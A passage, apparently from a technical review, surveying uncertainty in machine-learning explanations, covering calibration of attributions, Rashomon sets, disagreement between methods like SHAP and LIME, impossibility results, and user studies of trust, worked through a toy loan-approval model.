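*Calibrated Explanations for Regression* (2025) extends the method to numerical outcomes. The extended method adds the model's errors on calibration cases to the new prediction, which gives a distribution of plausible outcomes. Intervals from this distribution have guaranteed coverage for the outcome, on average over new cases. The method can also explain the probability that an outcome falls below a chosen threshold.

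*Fast Calibrated Explanations* alters the calibration set once in advance instead of altering each new case. This reduced the average time per explanation from 0.22 seconds to 0.002, but the weights no longer come with conditions such as "glucose above 106.5". For ordinary numerical predictions, the features also keep the same relative weights for every case, so the result is barely a local explanation.

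Other extensions deal with the width of the intervals. The documentation of the calibrated-explanations software describes a version that calibrates groups separately to counter biased data. This raised uncertainty significantly, as one would expect when each group has fewer calibration cases. *Ensured* (2024) ranks possible changes to a case partly by how much they would reduce epistemic uncertainty. ConformaDecompose (2026) estimates how much of a prediction's uncertainty is reducible. According to RC Trust's *When calibration makes uncertainty look larger*, the method does not directly separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, and its local intervals lack the coverage guarantee of the original global interval.

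### Calibration on altered inputs

A model that is perfectly calibrated for real applicants can still be badly calibrated for the altered inputs that explanation methods use. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) analyse how this miscalibration affects explanations.

Their global result concerns predictive power, which is how much the model's error falls when it sees the features in a set $S$ instead of having every feature altered. This is the quantity that SAGE divides among features. If the error measure is log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome), then

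$$\text{predictive power} = \text{baseline bias} + \text{information} - \text{calibration error}$$

The information term measures how informative the model's output for $S$ is about the outcome. The baseline bias measures the gap between the overall approval rate and the prediction when every feature is altered. Calibration error therefore directly lowers the apparent importance of a set of features.

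The loan model shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose its probabilities are correct and an analyst hides features by setting them to zero, so that an applicant with hidden income counts as a low earner:

| Feature the model sees | Baseline bias | Information | Calibration error | Predictive power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.046 | 0.133 | 0.024 | 0.155 |
| Existing loan | 0.046 | 0 | 0.172 | −0.126 |

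Given only loan status, the model predicts 0.4 or 0.2, although the real approval rate is 0.55 with or without a loan. The Shapley formula averages over both orders and gives the loan a global importance of −0.037. With perfect calibration, its importance would be +0.014. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the loan column makes this model's predictions worse.

For local explanations, Decker and colleagues prove an upper bound. Let $\phi(x)$ be the explanation of one prediction over $d$ features, and $\phi^*(x)$ the explanation that a perfectly calibrated model would have given. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

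$$\frac{1}{d}\,\|\phi(x) - \phi^*(x)\|^2 \;\le\; 2\,\text{CE}_{\max} + \sqrt{8\log(1/\delta)}$$

where $\text{CE}_{\max}$ is the largest calibration error over all sets of altered features. The bound links a population property to a single explanation, but it is too loose to be useful. At 95% confidence the last term is 4.9, however well calibrated the model is. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the left side can never exceed 4. The evidence that calibration matters for local explanations therefore has to come from experiments.

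### ReCalX and its benefits

Decker and colleagues' repair, ReCalX, builds on temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a number $T$ before converting them to probabilities. With two classes and $T = 2$, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.91. The order of the classes doesn't change, so neither does the predicted class. Ordinary temperature scaling uses one $T$ for all inputs, while ReCalX learns a different $T$ for each level of alteration, measured by the share of features hidden.

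ReCalX reduced the largest calibration error by 7% to 92% on tabular data and by 80% to 97% on photographs. Ordinary temperature scaling sometimes increased this error because it adjusts only for unaltered inputs. ReCalX also improved the explanations, but by less. On photographs, with LIME, KernelSHAP and a simpler method, average sensitivity to tiny changes in the image fell by 3% to 23%. On electricity data, removing the three features that SHAP ranked highest and retraining the model raised its loss by 33% with ReCalX and 24% without it, so the features ranked highest with ReCalX were harder to replace.

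The loan table shows a limitation of this approach. Each row hides one of the two features, so ReCalX would give both rows the same temperature. But the predictions based on income should be more extreme (0.8 and 0.3 instead of 0.7 and 0.4) and those based on the loan should be less extreme, so no single temperature can correct both.

ReCalX also suits questions about the outcome better than audits, because it hides the deployed model's overconfidence on altered inputs.

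### Which features make a prediction uncertain?

One can also explain the prediction's uncertainty itself, rather than report it beside the explanation. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations* (Chen, Du and Ji, 2022) describes an early method for text, which looks for words that lower a language model's confidence. In one example, a model correctly classified a text as positive with 69% confidence, and removing "dreadful" and "hard" raised this to 93%. The method is easy to understand, but confidence alone does not show whether the text is mixed or unfamiliar to the model.

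Another approach, by Bley and colleagues, explains a prediction's uncertainty by measuring how much each feature's attribution varies between several versions of a network. It requires attributions that add up to the prediction and involve no random sampling, which excludes LIME and sampled SHAP. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro instead treated this kind of variation as uncertainty about the explanation.

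The variance of a feature's attribution can mislead by itself. Suppose one network attributes +0.3 to income and −0.1 to the loan, and another attributes +0.1 to each. Both make the same prediction, yet each feature's attribution has a variance of 0.01. The negative covariance between the attributions cancels these variances in the prediction, but a list with one number per feature omits that covariance.

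In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) tested such lists with eight metrics on wine quality data and handwritten digits, and the metrics often disagreed. On the wine data with dropout, sampled SHAP had the best score for changing little when the input changes slightly. But when it was run repeatedly on the same input, its feature rankings had a correlation of only 0.005, compared with at least 0.96 for the three deterministic methods.

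Two kinds of metric were meant to test whether uncertainty in the input is attributed to the right features. One moves a feature far outside its usual range and checks whether it rises in the uncertainty ranking. The other compares the attributions with a mathematical approximation. Their scores were almost uncorrelated. On the digits, the first kind gave every method a negative score, which means the altered patches tended to fall in the ranking. Either the attributions or the metric failed, but the experiment can't determine which one.

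Schiller and colleagues conclude that no single metric is sufficient. They present their experiments as illustrations because the experiments used only two datasets and 100 test cases in each of five rounds. The disagreements are still a good reason to distrust a new method supported by only one favourable score.

### Choosing the explanation by the uncertainty

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, propose using the two kinds of uncertainty to decide what to show:

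| Epistemic uncertainty | Aleatoric uncertainty | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| High | Any | No explanation, only a warning that the model lacks data |
| Low | High | A counterfactual: the nearest training case with a different outcome |
| Low | Low | Feature importance, such as SHAP values |

Where outcomes are mixed, a case with the opposite outcome is usually close by, but a small change in the input can alter SHAP values considerably. SHAP values should be steadier where the classes are well separated. Zhu and colleagues found both effects in their experiments, where counterfactuals got closer and feature importance became less stable as aleatoric uncertainty rose.

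The first of these results is almost true by definition, because aleatoric uncertainty is high where different outcomes occur close together. It also exposes a problem with the rule. The loan model would predict refusal for a low earner without a loan, but the bank approves 40% of such applicants. The nearest training case with a different outcome is therefore another low earner without a loan who was approved, so the counterfactual involves no change to the applicant's features. With more features, exact matches would be rarer, but the nearest approved applicant might still have been approved by chance.

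Withholding explanations is reasonable if users would read them as facts about the world, but an applicant contesting a refusal still needs an explanation. It can show clearly which factors led to the refusal even when the model had too little data to justify relying on them.

### A medical method and five experts

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, combine attribution and uncertainty in one score, called egRUE. They train a second network to reconstruct a patient's data from the prediction network's internal summary. A poor reconstruction suggests that the patient differs from those in the training data. The score is

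$$\sigma(x) = \sum_j |x_j - \hat x_j|\;\omega_j$$

where $\hat x_j$ is the reconstructed value of feature $j$ and $\omega_j$ is that feature's share of the attribution for the prediction. A feature adds to the uncertainty only if it is both badly reconstructed and important.

In one case, the model wrongly predicted lung cancer for a 71-year-old man. The prediction's uncertainty score was 0.916, of which smoking contributed 0.48. An oncologist said that a yes/no entry for smoking was not enough and that doctors needed to know how much he smoked. Doctors could not have learned which information to collect from the score alone.

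On three of four medical datasets, the score correlated with the model's error more strongly than seven established approaches did. On the fourth, for colorectal cancer, a simple measure based on the predicted probabilities did better. Because egRUE measures how unfamiliar a patient is, it could miss aleatoric uncertainty, for instance when a very common type of patient has an even chance of being ill.

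Wang and colleagues also showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells, each with the model's prediction and uncertainty score. The experts agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong. They then saw which parts of the image made the model uncertain and said whether their confidence had changed. It tended to rise when the model was right, and to fall when the model was wrong and its uncertainty score was high. When the model was wrong but its uncertainty score was low, the effect was mixed, and in four responses confidence in the wrong answer increased. The experts who gave those four responses said that the explanation matched their own doubts.

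Wang and colleagues conclude that the explanations improve calibrated trust, but the study is far too small to establish this. The 30 responses came from only five people judging six images, and even if the responses were independent, the 95% interval for the 40% agreement rate would run from about 25% to 58%. The study also had no comparison group that took a second look without an explanation, so some of the changes in confidence may have come from thinking again.

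## When equally good models or methods give different explanations

Two analysts can calculate a feature's importance exactly and still get different answers, either because they trained different models that predict equally well or because they applied different explanation methods to the same model. An uncertainty interval for one method on one model doesn't account for either source of disagreement.

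### The Rashomon set

Breiman named the first problem the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the Rashomon set as every model in a class $\mathcal{F}$ whose expected error is at most $\epsilon$ above that of a reference model:

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}\,L(f,Z) \le \mathbb{E}\,L(f_{\text{ref}},Z) + \epsilon \,\}$$

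Here $L$ measures a model's error on a case $Z$, and the analyst chooses $f_{\text{ref}}$ and $\epsilon$ in advance. Fisher and colleagues express permutation importance as a ratio of errors, called model reliance. A value of 1 means that shuffling the feature leaves the model's error unchanged, and 2 means that the error doubles. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in the Rashomon set.

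Suppose $\mathcal{F}$ contains every possible table of four approval probabilities, the reference is the loan model, which has the correct probabilities, and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. The loan model's squared error is 0.175, so the set contains every table with a squared error of at most 0.185.

| | Reliance of the loan model | Lowest in the set | Highest in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.83 | 1.49 | 2.07 |
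| Existing loan | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.22 |

Every good model relies on income, but a good model can ignore loans, as the additive model $0.3 + 0.5\,I$ does. At the other extreme, another good model doubles the effect of a loan. Its probabilities are 0.5 for low earners without a loan and 0.1 for those with one, and 0.6 for high earners without a loan and 1.0 for those with one.

Finding the two extremes is the difficult part. Fisher and colleagues give procedures for linear and kernel models but describe the problem as open for neural networks. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) lists every good tree in its class, so an analyst can calculate each tree's reliance and take the minimum and maximum.

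Fisher and colleagues used the range to study COMPAS, a proprietary model that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They could not inspect it, so they fitted kernel models that predicted its scores from public records. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors. To reach this conclusion, they had to assume that at least one good model in their class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company can check.

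### Why the range is not a confidence interval

With unlimited data, a confidence interval for one model's reliance shrinks to a point, but the loan's range would stay at 1.00 to 1.22 because the models at both ends predict equally well. The range narrows only if the analyst sets a smaller tolerance, such as $\epsilon = 0.0025$, which gives 1.06 to 1.17. A range over models therefore has no coverage level such as 95%.

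The range from model class reliance also doesn't show which values within it are more plausible. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) criticises model class reliance for giving only a range and no estimate. Counting how many good models have each value would not necessarily solve this. Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick (2025), in *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning*, point out that many different trees can divide the cases in exactly the same way, so a simple count favours whichever division the most trees produce.

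Sampling error comes on top of the range, because the analyst has to estimate from limited data which models belong in the set. Fisher and colleagues prove bounds that allow for this by raising the tolerance to

$$\epsilon + 2B\sqrt{\frac{\log(3/\delta)}{2n}}$$

and then adding a further margin to the reliance itself. $B$ is the most that a model's error on one case can differ from the reference model's, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure for each end of the range. With 10,000 applicants, $B = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the tolerance rises from 0.01 to 0.039. Fisher and colleagues call the resulting intervals impractically wide and use a bootstrap in their applications. A report of model class reliance should therefore state the tolerance and give a sampling interval for each end of the range.

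### A hundred networks with similar accuracy

For neural networks, researchers can only sample the Rashomon set by training repeatedly. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained 100 networks under each of several conditions, varying the starting weights, the order of the training data, the random units that dropout switched off, or all three at once. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within a set margin of the best, trying margins from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

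They took pairs of these networks that predicted the same class for the same case, and measured the share of the most important features that the two explanations had in common. On three tabular datasets, the overlap was generally lowest when the starting weights changed, and similarly low when everything changed at once. It was higher when only the data order or dropout changed. The pattern was similar for all four explanation methods they tried, including gradients and integrated gradients.

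The differences between conditions were smaller on two image datasets. Apicella and colleagues suggest that chance agreement is more likely there because the top 10% of an image contains about 307 values. But the top 10% of two random rankings overlap by 10% on average, however many features there are. They also suggest that the image networks' design makes them learn similar features. This is more plausible, but they could not test it because they used a different design for the tabular data.

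The number of good models was a poor guide to how much they disagreed. On the tabular data, varying the starting weights often gave the smallest Rashomon sets but the most disagreement. On one set of photographs, the networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point, yet at least two networks predicted different classes for up to about half of the images. This measure counts an image even if only one network's prediction differs from the rest, so a typical pair would disagree less often.

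Apicella and colleagues recommend that anyone who averages attributions over several networks also report the standard deviation of those attributions, or how often each feature is among the most important. This is good advice, but the spread covers only the models that this training procedure reaches, and the full Rashomon set could contain models with quite different explanations.

Some of this instability is unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, and a computer has checked the proof. For example, if one good model relies more on the bank's income column in euros and another on the one in dollars, a faithful ranking has to change between them. Declaring a tie makes the ranking stable but incomplete, because it leaves the pair unordered. For someone who wants to learn about income,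 a tie is the more useful answer.

### Different methods, same prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. All but one said that the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. They judged disagreement by which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures:

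| Measure | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top $k$ features that appear in both lists |
| Rank agreement | The same, counting only features in the same position |
| Sign agreement | The same, counting only features with the same sign |
| Signed rank agreement | The same, counting only features with the same position and sign |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between two rankings of chosen features |
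| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of chosen features that both methods put in the same order |

They applied six methods to models for tables, text and images. They ran the sampling methods until the results stabilised, so computation error explains little of the disagreement. For a network trained on criminal records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but they compared the top five of only seven features. Any two top-five lists must then share at least three features, so the score cannot fall below 0.6, and random lists would average 0.71.

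On news articles, where each word is a feature, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Results for photographs depended on the size of the features. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored large patches, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies compared pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on when the two disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, 7% of the time. The most common reasons were that a method had better theory or was more recent (33%) and that an explanation matched intuition (32%). Relying on intuition is risky, because an explanation that looks wrong may accurately describe a faulty model. One participant noticed that gradient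 × input gave weight only to age and race, which could indicate biased data.

Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses about everyday work (12 of 14 people) described either arbitrary personal rules for resolving disagreements between explanations or no way of resolving them. With so few people, the 95% interval would run from about 60% to 96% even if they were a random sample. The finding is still worrying, since only two of the 14 proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

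### Why the methods disagree

The disagreements had a pattern. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two groups disagreed with each other. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* explains this by showing that eight popular methods all fit a linear model $g$ to the original model $f$ around an input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_g\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\big]$$

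Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch between the two models. The methods differ in how they change the input and in what they try to match:

| Method | Change to the input | What $g$ has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Adds vanishingly small noise | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Adds noise | Gradients |
| C-LIME (a variant of LIME) | Adds noise | Outputs |
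| Integrated gradients | Scales the input by a random fraction | Gradients |
| Gradient × input | Scales the input by a fraction close to 1 | Gradients |
| LIME | Switches off random features, favouring small changes | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Switches off random features, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Switches features one at a time | Outputs |

Even a linear model can get two different explanations. For $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$ at the input (1, 5), the first three methods return the coefficients, (2, 1), so $x_1$ is more important. The other five multiply the coefficients by the input and return (2, 5), so $x_2$ is more important. Both answers are exact. The coefficients describe how fast the output changes with each feature, and the products describe how much each feature adds compared with a value of zero.

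The paper recommends methods that recover a linear model's coefficients, which for continuous data are the first three. This is sensible for someone who wants to know the effect of a small change, but someone who wants to divide up a prediction needs the second answer.

Its "no free lunch" theorem states that no explanation is accurate everywhere unless the simple model can match the original exactly. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error any simple model can achieve. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least $d$. For additive explanations of the loan model, $d$ is 0.1, measured in probability. The explanation $0.4 + 0.7\,I - 0.2\,L$ is exactly right for a low earner with a loan and for anyone who differs from that applicant in one feature. For a high earner without a loan, it gives an impossible probability of 1.1 instead of 0.7.

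The choice of perturbation in a benchmark can also determine which explanation method does best. When the researchers set features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP and the other methods that scale or switch off features did best, but when they added noise, gradients and SmoothGrad did best.

### Is inconsistency a kind of uncertainty?

Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, argue that inconsistency between explanations is "a form of uncertainty about which explanation is correct". As background, they cite the disagreement between LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, and earlier work that combines explainers in weighted averages. Their own experiments use only one method, LUX, which generates an if-then rule for each case, and measure how much the rules for neighbouring cases contradict each other.

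For the loan model, such a method might explain one refusal with "if income is low, refuse" and one approval with "if there is an existing loan, approve". Each rule is right for its own applicant, but they conflict for a low earner with a loan. Bobek and Mozolewski score a rule by averaging its conflicts with the rules of nearby cases. Each conflict counts for more if the two rules cover many of the same cases, with an adjustment for shared features and confidence. To repair a rule that is too general, they add a condition learned from the disputed cases, such as "and income is high". This lowered the score by 10.6% on average.

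Here inconsistency is good evidence of a mistake. The two rules conflict about the same prediction, so at least one must be wrong. Querying the model shows that the second rule is too general, since the model gives a low earner with a loan a probability of only 0.2.

The argument does not apply to methods with different targets. For a high earner with a loan, the loan's contribution is 0.20 when measured by removing it, 0.05 as a SHAP value, and zero under integrated gradients with a low earner without a loan as the baseline. All three numbers are exact, but their average of 0.08 and standard deviation of 0.10 could be misread as an uncertain effect that might be zero. The average is not the answer to any question the applicant might have, and adding a fourth method would change it without bringing it closer to any true value.

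Disagreement between methods indicates error when they estimate the same quantity, as KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP do when they use the same missing-feature rule and background sample. The analyst therefore has to check what each method estimates before interpreting the differences between their results.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree more. This may make explanations less confusing, but agreement is not evidence that they are faithful to the model. The linear example suggests that such training could also distort a model needlessly, since two exact methods can disagree about a model that is already as simple as possible.

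### When exact attributions are no better than guessing

Choosing one method and calculating it exactly may still not answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for complete and linear methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the model's average prediction over the baseline. Linearity means that, if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

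Suppose a user wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls as one feature increases slightly. The user may apply any decision rule to the attributions. Let specificity be the rule's lowest probability of a correct answer over all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity the same for the second. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

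The theorem has two main conditions. First, the feature must be continuous around the input, and some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that the user cares about. Second, the class of models must be rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with different piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second condition, but linear models do not.

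A model with one feature shows the problem. Let the baseline be uniform between −1 and 1, and let the input be 0. Completeness then leaves only one possible attribution, which is the output at 0 minus the average output:

| Model | Behaviour near 0 | Average output | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ everywhere | Rises | 0 | 0 |
| $-x$ everywhere | Falls | 0 | 0 |
| $x$ up to 0.5, then a slope of −3 | Rises | −0.25 | 0.25 |
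| $-x$ up to 0.5, then a slope of −5 | Falls | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Neither value shows whether the output rises or falls. The attributions are exact, so their error bars would have zero width. The first two rows also show that a feature with an attribution of zero can still have an effect. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a clinical-trial study that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that eligibility criteria had no effect.

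The theorem concerns the worst case, which trained networks might not reach, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used each method's explanations to judge whether raising a feature by up to a tenth of its range would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method did well on images.

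### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to define the task first and then query the model. An applicant who asks whether repaying a loan would help needs only one extra query. Checking whether a model responds to any change within a range takes more. If the output cannot change faster than $L$ per unit, $n$ random queries over a range of length $\delta$ detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

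$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each query has a 40% chance of success, so five queries give 92%. The cost grows quickly if the effect depends on several features at once. With ten features, the chance per query falls to $0.4^{10}$, or about one in 9,500, and reaching 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. That is feasible for a bank or an auditor, but not for an applicant who receives only a letter with SHAP values.

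Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study what such a recipient can learn. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some patterns of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone left possible. SHAP values are not informative if the model could be any decision tree, and gradients are not informative if it could be any differentiable function. Both become informative for simpler models, such as trees of limited depth or functions with small gradients and little curvature. They conclude that the problem is applying local explanations to arbitrarily complex models, not bad algorithms.

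They suggest giving information about the model's robustness or stability along with the explanation. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that the gradient of the score with respect to income is 0.7. The gradient alone does not limit what the model predicts at any other income. If the bank also guarantees that the gradient changes by at most 1 per unit of income, then raising income by 0.1 must raise the score by between 0.065 and 0.075. An applicant might want to know this range, and it can't be worked out from the spread between methods.

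## What people do with an explanation and its uncertainty

A correct range helps applicants only if they understand it and can act on it. Researchers have tested how people use explanations and their uncertainty, and the results depend heavily on which outcome they measured.

### Trust, reliance and decision quality

Trust is an attitude towards a model. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022), a review of 97 user studies, describes it as a mix of confidence in the model's accuracy, comfort with using it, and willingness to let it decide. Researchers often measure trust with questionnaires. Reliance is behaviour, such as changing one's answer to match the model's. Decision quality is how often the final decision is right, or how close it is to the right answer.

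A loan officer can rely on a model without trusting it, perhaps for lack of time. If the model is right about 75% of applicants and the officer alone is right about 65%, following the model every time improves the decisions, whether or not the officer trusts it. If the model were less accurate than the officer, following it every time would make the decisions worse.

In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2023) measured all three outcomes. They asked 112 people recruited online to predict whether someone earned more than $100,000, then showed them a model's prediction and let them change their answer. Participants rated their reliance and trust from 1 to 7 each time. When they switched to the model's answer, their reliance ratings were 33% higher than in other trials, but trust ratings were only 5.5% higher. In 29% of the trials where person and model agreed, participants rated their reliance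 below 3, so agreement is weak evidence of reliance and even weaker evidence of trust.

### Local and global explanations

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested which explanations expose unfair treatment. They trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS records to predict reoffending, and showed six defendants to each of 160 people recruited online. For two of the six, changing the defendant's race would have changed the prediction. Each participant saw one style of explanation:

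| Style | Scope | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Global | The weight of each feature, as a string of plus or minus signs |
| Demographic | Global | The share of past defendants in each category who had the predicted outcome |
| Sensitivity | Local | The changes that would reverse this prediction, such as a different race |
| Case-based | Local | The share of identical past cases with the predicted outcome, or else the nearest case |

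Participants rated the fairness of each prediction from 1 to 7. They gave lower ratings when race had decided the outcome, and this difference was larger with local explanations. The evidence is clearest in the comparison of sensitivity and influence explanations (p = 0.02). Two other comparisons between a local and a global style showed a difference in the same direction, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.07 for each).

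A sensitivity explanation that mentioned race lowered ratings only among participants who already thought using race was unfair, about two thirds of the sample. Global explanations, especially influence explanations, further raised ratings among participants who already approved of using machine learning for such decisions.

Scope is probably not the only reason for these differences. The sensitivity explanation included race exactly when changing it would have changed the prediction, while someone reading a list of weights had to work out whether a small weight could have made that difference. The case-based style also showed how uncertain a prediction was, through the share of matching cases that supported it. That share tended to be low when the prediction depended on race, because those predictions were all close calls, with an average model confidence of 52%. Participants judged this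 style slightly less fair overall than the global ones. Dodge and colleagues measured only perceived fairness, so their results don't show whether anyone would have relied on the model less or made better decisions.

An explanation that makes unfairness easier to see can lower trust. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) surveyed 818 people, most of them not experts, about a model that recommended loans to 24% of men and 1.4% of women in test data. Across six designs for displaying local explanations, people who understood the model better trusted it less (a correlation of −0.28), and differences in perceived bias accounted for nearly all of this relationship.

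They then ran three controlled comparisons. The effects below are in standard deviations:

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit numbers to a plot | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Using a more complicated display of the same biased model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

Lower trust was the right response to this model, so the top row is a good result. The bottom row is more worrying, because it means a designer can raise trust by making bias harder to notice, even if people understand individual predictions almost as well.

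Kaufman and colleagues measured trust with questionnaires and did not test reliance. Their comprehension test asked which features had influenced the prediction and in which direction, so it favoured displays that state this outright. They used the same SHAP-based feature contributions across the displays where possible, so a high score for "LIME" reflects the design of its charts and not the quality of its surrogate.

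Papantonis and Belle showed one of their four groups a local and a global SHAP chart in addition to the model's confidence and error rates. In a test afterwards, 64% of this group correctly named the most important feature for a particular person, compared with nobody in the other groups. Random guessing would have given the other groups some correct answers, so the right answer was probably counterintuitive. The group that saw the charts was also better at predicting the model's output and at choosing changes that would alter it, but no better at spotting the model's errors.

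Only this group had to pass a short quiz about explanations before taking part, so selection may explain some of its advantage. The charts always appeared together, so the experiment can't show which one helped. Papantonis and Belle cite a 2021 study by Wang and Yin that separated them and found that local explanations improved people's measured understanding, while global ones made people think they understood better.

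### Uncertainty about the explanation

The masking study of BayesLIME did not show participants any intervals. *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) did show people the uncertainty of each feature's contribution, but that uncertainty came from imprecise measurements, not from LIME's sampling. If LIME's coefficient for a wine's alcohol content is $w$ and the reading is $x \pm \epsilon$, the contribution is $w(x \pm \epsilon)$. The study generated plausible readings, calculated the contribution for each, and displayed a 90% range as a plus-or-minus number.

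They compared this with suppression, which adds a penalty to LIME's fit for relying on uncertain features. In one example, suppression shrank alcohol's contribution to a wine's score from 2.5 to 1.3 and vinegar taint's from −1.2 to −0.5. It also changed the contributions of three precisely measured features to compensate, and the sum of all five contributions rose from 2.3 to 2.6. Suppression therefore changes the explanation, whereas leaving out the error bars would only hide its uncertainty.

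In the main experiment, 131 people recruited online decided whether to accept or reject wines, judging 15 with each version of the system they used. Showing the uncertainty increased the average time per wine from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds but did not improve trust or decisions. Suppression raised the average trust rating from 1.35 to 1.92, where 1 means "slightly agree" that the system is accurate and 2 means "agree". It also raised the average number of correct decisions from 12.6 to 13.9 out of 15.

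This improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the system's score was on the correct side of the threshold for every wine. Anyone who copied it would have made 15 correct decisions. When the system is always right, anything that encourages people to rely on it improves their decisions, but the same display could do harm when the system is wrong. Wang and colleagues left that case for future work.

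In their interviews with 12 other people, some participants drew poor inferences from correct ranges. One thought that a wine's low vinegar taint should count in its favour, but the system gave it −0.1 with an uncertainty of 1.0, so she raised her estimate of the wine's score by 1.0. Others considered only the worst case or only the best. Some became less certain about the score after seeing the ranges for individual features, although the score's range already included that uncertainty. Another expected the separate uncertainties to add up to the total, but independent errors partly cancel, so ±1.5 and ±1.2 combine to about ±1.9, not ±2.7.

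Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, studied interval counterfactuals, which give ranges of changes sufficient to alter a prediction. These ranges are not error bars. A point counterfactual might be that a model would value a house at €50,000 less if its garden were 40 square metres. An interval version might give 35 to 45 square metres, where any value in the range is enough. If several features have ranges, any combination of values within them should work.

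The researchers set the width of these ranges to 10% of each feature's full range. The ranges therefore have no coverage level, and more data would not narrow them. They describe how much freedom an applicant has in making the change, which may be more useful to the applicant than a statistical interval.

Röber and colleagues randomly assigned 236 people to see no explanation, SHAP values, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. Participants first estimated the prices of 20 houses with the help of a model's predictions and any explanations they were assigned. The interval group's errors were about 0.16 standard deviations smaller than those of the group without explanations (p < 0.05). The reductions for SHAP values (0.10) and point counterfactuals (0.12) were not statistically significant. The three types of explanation did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment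 supports only the claim that interval counterfactuals were better than no explanation, and not the researchers' conclusion that they are superior to the other types. None of the explanations helped people anticipate the model's predictions for new houses.

To measure reliance, the researchers then gave participants 30 more houses and asked whether they or the model should estimate each price. The interval group chose the model more often than the group without explanations, but only when all ten features were visible. When three were hidden, every group chose the model most of the time and the difference disappeared. Perhaps people who lacked information saw little point in relying on their own judgement, whatever they had learned from the explanations. People tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves, so relying more on the model probably helped here. The study did not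 vary the model's accuracy, so it can't show whether people would have relied less on a bad model.

### Uncertainty about the prediction

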